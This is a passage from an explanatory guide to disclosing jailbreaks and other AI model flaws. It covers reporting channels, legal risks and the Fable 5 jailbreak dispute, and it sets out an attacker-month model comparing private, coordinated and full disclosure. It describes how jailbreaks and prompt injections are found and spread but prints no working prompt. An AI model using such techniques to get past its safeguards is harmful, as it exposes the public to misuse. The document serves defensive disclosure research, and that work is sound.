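Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to write to people they knew on the relevant teams, which most researchers can't do. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many researchers who study AI flaws didn't know about the reporting routes that OpenAI and Anthropic do have, and that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

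Restrictive terms can also push people towards full disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn vendors against making legal threats or breaking promises to researchers, citing an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

The researcher also has to consider her own legal position. A company's "safe harbour", its promise not to take action against people who follow its reporting rules, may not cover jailbreaks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection for outside evaluators as one of three obstacles to fixing AI flaws. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), security agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published joint advice to vendors on 15 July 2026 on running disclosure programmes, including safe-harbour wording. A company could follow that advice for its software and still exclude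 jailbreaks from its safe harbour.

How a researcher learned of a flaw also matters. In *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, Chawake (2026) describes how a judge ordered a published iPhone exploit offline after a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets. Taking down the page can't remove copies people have already saved, and those copies stay useful if Apple can't patch the flaw. A researcher who found a weakness while working for a company or under a testing contract should get legal advice before publishing.

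Some material, notably sexual images of children, is illegal to possess for any reason. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gave guidance on such images. A researcher who suspects that a model would produce them shouldn't generate any as proof. She can report the weakness and let the developer and the authorities decide how to confirm it.

### One report for several recipients

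In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a tool for doing part of this.

Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. These counts overstate the options for someone reporting a weapons jailbreak, because they include the companies' forms for ordinary security flaws. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. The designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail.

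Reporters using FLARE-AI first classify the flaw and then see only the relevant questions. They must fill in six fields. The tool produces a standard report, which they can download and send themselves or pass to several organisations at once.

Researchers can report attacks through VINCE, the system that the CERT Coordination Center uses to handle vulnerability reports. Specialists there review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and with businesses that build on their models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE numbers, which could give developers the shared catalogue of jailbreaks they have lacked.

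MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), which announced the tool, called it a demo and said that reports were reaching only the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For now a researcher can use it to write a clear report and bring in CERT, but she should still contact each developer herself.

In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would notify every affected company at once. It would also check the identity of people who submit reports, grade each jailbreak with the help of outside specialists, and help the finder publish once the embargo ends. Participating companies would pay for the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how often each company's models fail and how long fixes take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as a first step towards it.

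The proposal has some weaknesses. A body that held working attacks on every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Its identity checks might deter people who fear legal trouble, and it would depend on money from the companies whose flaws it graded. The proposal would probably still be safer than the present arrangement, in which a careful researcher sends the same attack to several companies and each company grades it alone. The published statistics might be the most valuable part, because later researchers could use them to judge how long an embargo a company needs.

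On 14 July 2026, the US government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). It doesn't help researchers whose finding is a prompt that attacks an AI model.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Some people who find jailbreaks distrust all of these routes. The best known is Pliny the Liberator, who usually publishes his work. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, he claimed to have "liberated" it, SecurityWeek reported. He said he did this by prompting several AI agents, and later published what he described as the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove anyone had broken its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude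 Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

The government's order took the model offline three days after the release. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying and cataloguing AI flaws, blames Pliny's post for this in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11* (2026). Axios traces the order to Amazon's calls to officials, and its account is more detailed and fits better with Anthropic's description of the technique.

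In July, Pliny reportedly said that he had a universal jailbreak and would not release it because he feared that doing so would lead to more model bans. The claim is unverified. His fear was reasonable, since officials had withdrawn a model in June over a much narrower technique. But his reason concerns how governments react, not whether criminals would gain from the jailbreak. It also isn't a reason to keep the technique from the developer, which could work on a fix without announcing it publicly.

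### The case against withholding

One objection to withholding a technique is that others may already have it. 0DIN says it already held 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5 when Pliny's made the news, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. These are 0DIN's own figures, and it promotes its scanning tool alongside them. They may also include narrow jailbreaks, since FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal one for Fable 5. Even so, a researcher should assume that other people have techniques similar to hers and could leak or sell them.

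The possibility that others already have the technique is a strong argument against silence but a weaker one against a private report. It means the developer needs to hear about the technique sooner. The public may not need the prompt at all, because a prompt that only a few skilled people know is much less dangerous than one that anyone can paste into a chatbot. A short embargo can be useful even if the prompt will eventually get out.

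Another objection is that outsiders can't check a claim when the evidence is secret. Readers of Pliny's June posts had to choose between his word and Anthropic's. The order against Fable 5 caused the same problem on a larger scale. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. When evidence is secret, false or exaggerated claims are easy to make, and companies can dismiss true ones.

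A researcher can give fairly good evidence that a jailbreak works without publishing the prompt. She can ask a witness whom both sides respect, such as a government testing institute or an academic with no stake in the result, to choose some requests and watch her run them with and without the jailbreak. The witness can then publish the success rate without seeing the prompt. The researcher can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code that anyone can calculate from the text but that doesn't reveal it. If she releases the prompt later, readers can confirm that she had it when she published the hash. The hash doesn't show that the prompt worked, so she needs the witness as well. Anthropic did something similar when it showed Amazon's report to Moussouris, although Anthropic chose her.

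The objection that developers control what the public learns is harder to answer. If only the company knows the details, it can announce a fix that covers one example, call the finding minor, or say nothing. Developers are sometimes more open. *Policy Pulse* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks. But AISI is a government institute whose cooperation OpenAI wants, and an independent researcher can't count on the same treatment.

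A researcher can partly protect herself by agreeing on terms with the company before she sends it the details, and by telling it that she will publish a short factual account, including its response, on a fixed date. Signing an agreement that forbids such an account leaves her little defence, which is probably the best reason to refuse these agreements, even when the reward is large.

### When the embargo ends and nothing has been fixed

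When a software vendor misses the deadline to fix a flaw, the researcher who found it usually publishes all the details, and users can then stop using the program or block the attack themselves. Doing the same with a jailbreak means releasing the prompt while it still works and before anyone can protect the victims.

A deadline backed by a threat to publish a working weapons prompt also puts little pressure on a company that knows the researcher is responsible, because the company won't believe she would do it. She can credibly threaten to publish the dates of her reports, the models affected, the type of harm and the success rate, because she would be glad to do so.

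Before she does, she should run the attack again, since the company may have fixed it without telling her, and ask what it has done. What she does next depends on why the flaw is still open:

- If the company has a fix nearly ready, she can extend the embargo once, by a few weeks and to a fixed date. A second request should come with test results that show progress.
- If it has tried and can't remove the flaw completely, more waiting achieves little. She can publish a description together with whatever partial defences the company has found.
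- If it never replied, or says that the behaviour isn't a flaw, she can publish her account and name the company. She should also send the full details to government testers and to other developers whose models are vulnerable.
- If the attack is a prompt injection, she should tell users which feature to turn off, even if the company objects.

A company that isn't bothered by bad publicity may ignore all of this. Posting the prompt might embarrass the company more, because journalists could try the attack themselves. The researcher can get much of that effect by demonstrating the attack to a journalist or an independent tester without sharing the prompt. If that fails too, publishing the prompt probably wouldn't have persuaded the company either, and it would have exposed strangers to harm.

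The researcher also needs to decide what to do with the parts she withheld. They may become harmless when the company retires the model or free models become as capable. She can check once or twice a year by rerunning the attack on newer models to see whether it still works. Once the withheld material no longer helps attackers, she can release it so that other researchers can test her original claim.

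## Adding up the estimates: worked cases with numbers

Often, some of the estimates from the earlier steps favor publishing and others favor withholding. For example, publishing a jailbreak might bring the fix forward by two months but also give the jailbreak to 80 more people. Comparing these effects requires a common unit, so the simple model below counts the months in which attackers can use the flaw. The model was made for this reference and its inputs are invented, so it can't predict what a real publication would do. It can show which estimates affect the answer most and how wrong they can be before the answer changes.

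### Counting attacker-months

Suppose A people who want to misuse a flaw already know the attack, and publishing it would teach it to D more people like them. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) The developer fixes the flaw after t months, and a share r of attempts (the residual bypass rate) still succeeds afterward. The researcher looks ahead T months, perhaps because she expects freely available models to do the same work by then.

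Each attacker has t months of full use, then T − t months in which only a share r of attempts succeeds. The attacker's exposure, E, is the equivalent number of months of full use:

E = t + r × (T − t)

If the fix takes 3 months of a 12-month period and then lets through 10% of attempts for the remaining 9, E is 3 + 0.1 × 9, or 3.9 months. The harm is the number of attackers times E, which for 20 attackers is 78 attacker-months.

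The formula counts every attempt before the fix as a success, so if an attack worked 50% of the time before the fix and 5% afterwards, r should be 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1.

After a private report, only the original A people have the attack. After full disclosure, A + D people have it, but for less time if publicity makes the developer hurry. Full disclosure therefore does less harm only if

(A + D) ÷ A < E after a private report ÷ E after full disclosure

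The left side is the factor by which publication increases the number of attackers, and the right side is the factor by which it shortens exposure. If publishing triples the number of attackers, it has to cut exposure to less than a third of its previous length to help defenders more than attackers.

When a great many people already know the attack, the left side is close to 1, so even a slightly faster fix makes publication worthwhile. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar result by modeling a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws cheaply. Such a hacker would probably find many of the flaws even without disclosure.

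The severity of the harm doesn't affect which option is better. If each attacker-month costs victims $10,000 instead of $1,000, both options become ten times worse. The number of affected models doesn't affect the comparison either, provided the developers all respond alike. But if the jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, t is 12 months for that model whatever the researcher does, so publishing only adds attackers.

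The inequality also limits how much publishing can help. In the best case for publishing, the developer would have ignored a private report for the whole period but fixes the flaw on the day of publication. Exposure then falls from T to r × T, so publishing can reduce harm only if r is below A ÷ (A + D). If publishing doubles the number of attackers, a fix that stops less than half of the attempts cannot make up for the increase.

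### Four cases over one year

The table gives invented inputs for four kinds of flaw, with T set at 12 months.

| Case | Already know (A) | Added by publishing (D) | Fix after a private report | Fix after full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 20 | 30 | 6 months, r = 0.05 | 1 month, r = 0.05 |
| Narrow jailbreak | 20 | 80 | 3 months, r = 0.1 | 0.5 months, r = 0.1 |
| General method of attack | 2 | 10 | None | 9 months, r = 0.5 |
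| Widely known trick | 1,000 | 50 | 6 months, r = 0.5 | 4 months, r = 0.5 |

These inputs give the following results.

| Case | Attackers multiplied by | Exposure divided by | Harm after a private report | Harm after full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 2.5 | 4.06 | 126 | 77.5 |
| Narrow jailbreak | 5 | 2.36 | 78 | 165 |
| General method of attack | 6 | 1.14 | 24 | 126 |
| Widely known trick | 1.05 | 1.125 | 9,000 | 8,400 |

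For the software flaw, publishing helps because it cuts exposure from 6.3 months to 1.55. But the advantage disappears if the fix takes more than about two months after publication. The study of software vendors described earlier found that disclosure made a patch about 2.5 times as likely at any moment, which would shorten an average wait of six months to 2.4. With a 2.4-month wait, full disclosure causes 144 attacker-months of harm, more than the private report does.

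The fix also has to reach users. If a vendor releases a patch after one month and users install it at a steady rate over the next four, the result is the same as if everyone had installed it at month 3, and full disclosure again does more harm. Real updates can take longer. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes made by the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of Android, took to reach Android products. The median was 21.5 days for Android's monthly kernel branches but 181 days for Pixel phones, though the Pixel figure is based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone.

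The residual rate of 5% may be optimistic too. *P2Patch* (2026) found that some official software fixes left a related gap open. A few of these gaps were still there in August 2026, although an attacker may not be able to reach all of them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs written by AI models. After a repair stopped the first exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. In the software case, publishing stops helping when r passes 16%. The 18% isn't directly comparable with that threshold, because the intervals weren't independent and a share of intervals isn't a share of attempts. But the results suggest testing a fix against people trying to get round it before assuming that r is small.

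**Narrow jailbreak.** The developer fixes the flaw much faster after publication, but five times as many people have the prompt, so harm rises from 78 attacker-months to 165. Full disclosure does less harm only if the developer would take about eight months or more to fix a privately reported flaw.

The answer also changes if the publication adds fewer than about 27 attackers. Suppose the researcher publishes a description without the prompt, only 20 more people manage to rebuild the attack, and the developer reacts just as quickly. The harm is then 66 attacker-months. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes releases that only show a weakness exists from those that make it much easier or cheaper to exploit. In the model, the size of D represents that difference.

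**General method of attack.** Publishing does much more harm than a private report here, and no plausible change to the fix time alters that. Even if publicity produced the partial fix on the first day, publishing would cause 72 attacker-months of harm, compared with 24 for a private report. Publishing would reduce harm only if more than 70 people already knew the method. The gap is smaller in a case like AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because AISI withheld much of what a reader would need to use the method and both companies built defences after its private report.

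**Widely known trick.** A thousand people already know this trick, so telling 50 more adds little risk, and a slightly faster fix is worth having. Publishing helps as long as more than 400 people know the trick, so the researcher doesn't need an accurate count. She does need a good estimate of how much sooner the developer would fix it. If publishing shortened the wait from six months to only a little over five, it would have no net benefit.

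### Adding a deadline to the narrow jailbreak

Full disclosure gives the 80 new attackers the prompt while it still works fully. Under coordinated disclosure they get it only after the fix. Suppose a deadline leads the developer to fix the narrow jailbreak after one month, and the researcher then publishes the prompt. Twenty people have full use of it for a month, and 100 people have whatever the fix leaves for the remaining 11:

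harm = A × t + (A + D) × r × (T − t)

If the fix lets through 10% of attempts (r = 0.1), the total is 20 × 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 11 = 130 attacker-months. Most of the harm comes after the fix, from the 80 newcomers. If the fix lets through only 1% of attempts, the total falls to 31.

| Option | Harm if r = 0.1 | Harm if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | 78 | 61.8 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 130 | 31 |
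| Full disclosure | 165 | 61.5 |

Coordinated disclosure causes 20 + 1,100 × r harm, and the private report causes 60 + 180 × r. These are equal when r is 40 ÷ 920, or about 0.043. The researcher therefore does less harm by setting the deadline and publishing if the fix lets through less than 4.3% of attempts, and by telling only the developer if it lets through more.

For other inputs, let s be the number of months by which the deadline speeds up the fix. The threshold for r is then

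A × s ÷ (A × s + D × (T − t))

The top line is the attacker-months that the faster fix saves. The other term, D × (T − t), is the time the new attackers have after publication. If the deadline doesn't speed up the fix, s and the threshold are both zero, and in the model, publishing the prompt after the fix does only harm. The next table changes one input of the narrow jailbreak at a time.

| Change | Coordinated disclosure does less harm if r is below |
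|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| The deadline brings the fix at month 2 instead of month 1 | 2.4% |
| Publication adds 20 attackers | 15.4% |
| Publication adds 400 attackers | 0.9% |
| Only 5 people already know the attack | 1.1% |
| 100 people already know the attack | 18.5% |
| Free models catch up after 6 months, so T is 6 | 9.1% |

The threshold moves by a factor of about 20 across these rows, mostly because of A and D, which researchers know least about. A researcher can lower D by leaving out the prompt. If that cuts the number of new attackers from 80 to 20, she can publish after a mediocre fix and still do less harm than she would by reporting the attack privately.

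A real fix can fall on either side of the 4.3% threshold. The best classifier that Peng and colleagues trained cut attacks similar to its training examples to about 0.4% of their original success rate, and altered versions to 6.4%. Publishing the prompt could therefore be justified if readers merely pasted it, but not if they reworked it. Peng and colleagues tested models from 2024, and they noted that attackers who knew the defence might design attacks around it. A researcher should therefore assume that at least 6.4% of the original success rate remains, unless someone has tried hard to break the fix.

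In this model, harm also rises if the developer misses the deadline. If the researcher publishes the jailbreak at month 1 and the fix arrives at month 2, with r at 0.1, the harm is 220 attacker-months. That is worse than immediate full disclosure, which in this example would have made the developer act within half a month.

Coordinated disclosure also makes the result in the software case less dependent on a very fast fix. If a 90-day deadline brings the fix to users at month 3, the harm is 82.5 attacker-months, close to the 77.5 for full disclosure and well below the 126 for a private report. The full-disclosure figure holds only if the vendor can protect everyone within a month.

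### What the model leaves out

**People who discover the attack later.** The model keeps A fixed, but attackers continue to find flaws. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is weakening all three conditions that coordinated disclosure needs to work: attackers don't yet know the flaw, the vendor patches it before they rediscover it, and users can install the patch before attackers turn it into an exploit.

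Suppose five more people find the narrow jailbreak each month, all among the 80 who would otherwise have learned it from the paper. With r at 0.1, the harm from the private report rises from 78 attacker-months to about 134, while the harm from coordinated disclosure rises only from 130 to about 133. Faster rediscovery can therefore make publication after a deadline reasonable even when the fix is poor. But AI may speed up fixes as well as attacks, though Heldt and colleagues found that models scored higher at repair than at attack in only two of their five non-public software environments.

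**Unequal attackers.** The model assumes that every attacker does equal damage, which is seldom realistic. People who already have a secret attack are usually more skilled than those who would learn it from a paper. If each of the 20 people who know the narrow jailbreak does ten times as much damage as a newcomer, total harm is 780 units with a private report and 462 with full disclosure, so publishing helps. Publishing becomes the better choice once the original attackers do about three times as much damage as newcomers. Skilled attackers also get past fixes more often. If half of their attempts still work after the fix, the totals become 1,500 and 1,382, and publishing barely helps.

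A newcomer can also be the more dangerous attacker. As with the earlier formula, counting months is misleading when an attacker needs only one good answer about a pathogen.

**Slow crimes.** The model starts counting harm as soon as someone has the attack, but a serious crime may take weeks of work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed model of novices who spend at least two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. It combines the number of attempts per year, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all of a developer's safeguards. Risk started rising quickly but took three months to pass the developer's limit, so a response within one month would have been in time.

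Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and say the approach is better suited to harms that require long work with an AI system than to those that require a few answers. If newcomers to the narrow jailbreak need a month of preparation before they can do damage, the estimated harm from full disclosure falls from 165 attacker-months to 121, which is still more than the 78 from the private report.

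**Repeated publications.** A developer may speed up its fix after the first paper on a trick, but later papers can't speed it up again. Suppose three papers on the widely known trick each add 50 attackers, and the developer shortens the time to a fix from six months to four only once. Together, the papers multiply the number of attackers by 1.15 but divide exposure by only 1.125, so they do harm overall, even though the first paper alone helped. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose a rule for the whole field.

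The calculation counts only attacks on the affected models, but a paper on a general method may also help other companies build safeguards that resist it. In the table, publishing the general method adds 102 attacker-months of harm, so publication is worthwhile only if it helps other developers prevent more than that. This is possible if many companies run similar classifiers, but a private warning to the same companies would prevent much of the harm without adding attackers.

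The formula leaves out benefits beyond security, such as accountability, education and scientific progress. It also leaves out the burden a fix places on harmless users. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, attackers lost access within hours, which would be an excellent result in attacker-months, even though everyone else lost access too.

### Which inputs someone could measure

The fix time, t, is the easiest to record, because a researcher can rerun the attack every week and note when it stops working. But she can't observe t both with and without publication for the same flaw. Estimating the effect of publishing would require comparing many similar flaws that researchers disclosed in different ways, and companies would have to share their dates. Some companies are also trying to shorten t. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports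 around the clock, and that it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

To measure r, a developer needs variations of the attack that it didn't use in training. Clymer and colleagues suggest taking a jailbreak that the developer's testers found, editing it into many versions and giving each version to a different tester. The developer can then test how well its patching works without waiting for the testers to find many separate jailbreaks. If an attack always worked before the fix, 68 blocked attempts in a row would show with 95% confidence that r is below the 4.3% threshold.

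A developer could count part of A from its own records. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified their activity using a standard list of attack techniques. A company that received a researcher's private report of an attack could similarly search for accounts that had already used it, then search again after publication to count new ones. Both counts would miss people who escaped detection, and one person may hold several accounts. The increase after publication could also overstate D, since curious users try famous jailbreaks without meaning harm.

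Before publication, D can only be estimated. A researcher could adapt Clymer and colleagues' method, which relies on how long a misuse attempt takes and how long people are willing to spend on it. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse the model. If 2% of them would spend the weeks needed to find the attack themselves and 10% would spend the hour needed to use a published prompt, A is 20 and A + D is 100, as in the narrow jailbreak. The researcher can time both tasks with volunteers, but she has to guess how many people would like to misuse the model and how patient they are. Landolt and colleagues had a similar problem with the inputs to their own model and used a panel of language models to estimate them. This is quick and better than leaving the inputs out, but it doesn't measure them.

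The four measures on Anthropic's draft severity scale largely overlap with the terms in the formula. Discoverability affects A, ease of weaponisation affects D, and capability gain and breadth affect how much harm each attacker-month does. The scores can't go straight into the formula because they are grades, not numbers of people. If companies recorded both the grades and what attackers did afterwards, researchers could eventually learn how many attackers each grade tends to correspond to.

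An independent body would be better placed than a single company to collect all this. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for reproducing each reported jailbreak and its variations, testing them on models across the industry and deciding what to disclose. The process would also include grading what CNAS calls diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. An attack that only one sophisticated team has would get the lowest grade, and a prompt that anyone can read online would get the highest. Grading diffusion before and after each publication would produce the first public evidence on D, the input that the worked cases depend on most and that researchers currently have to invent.
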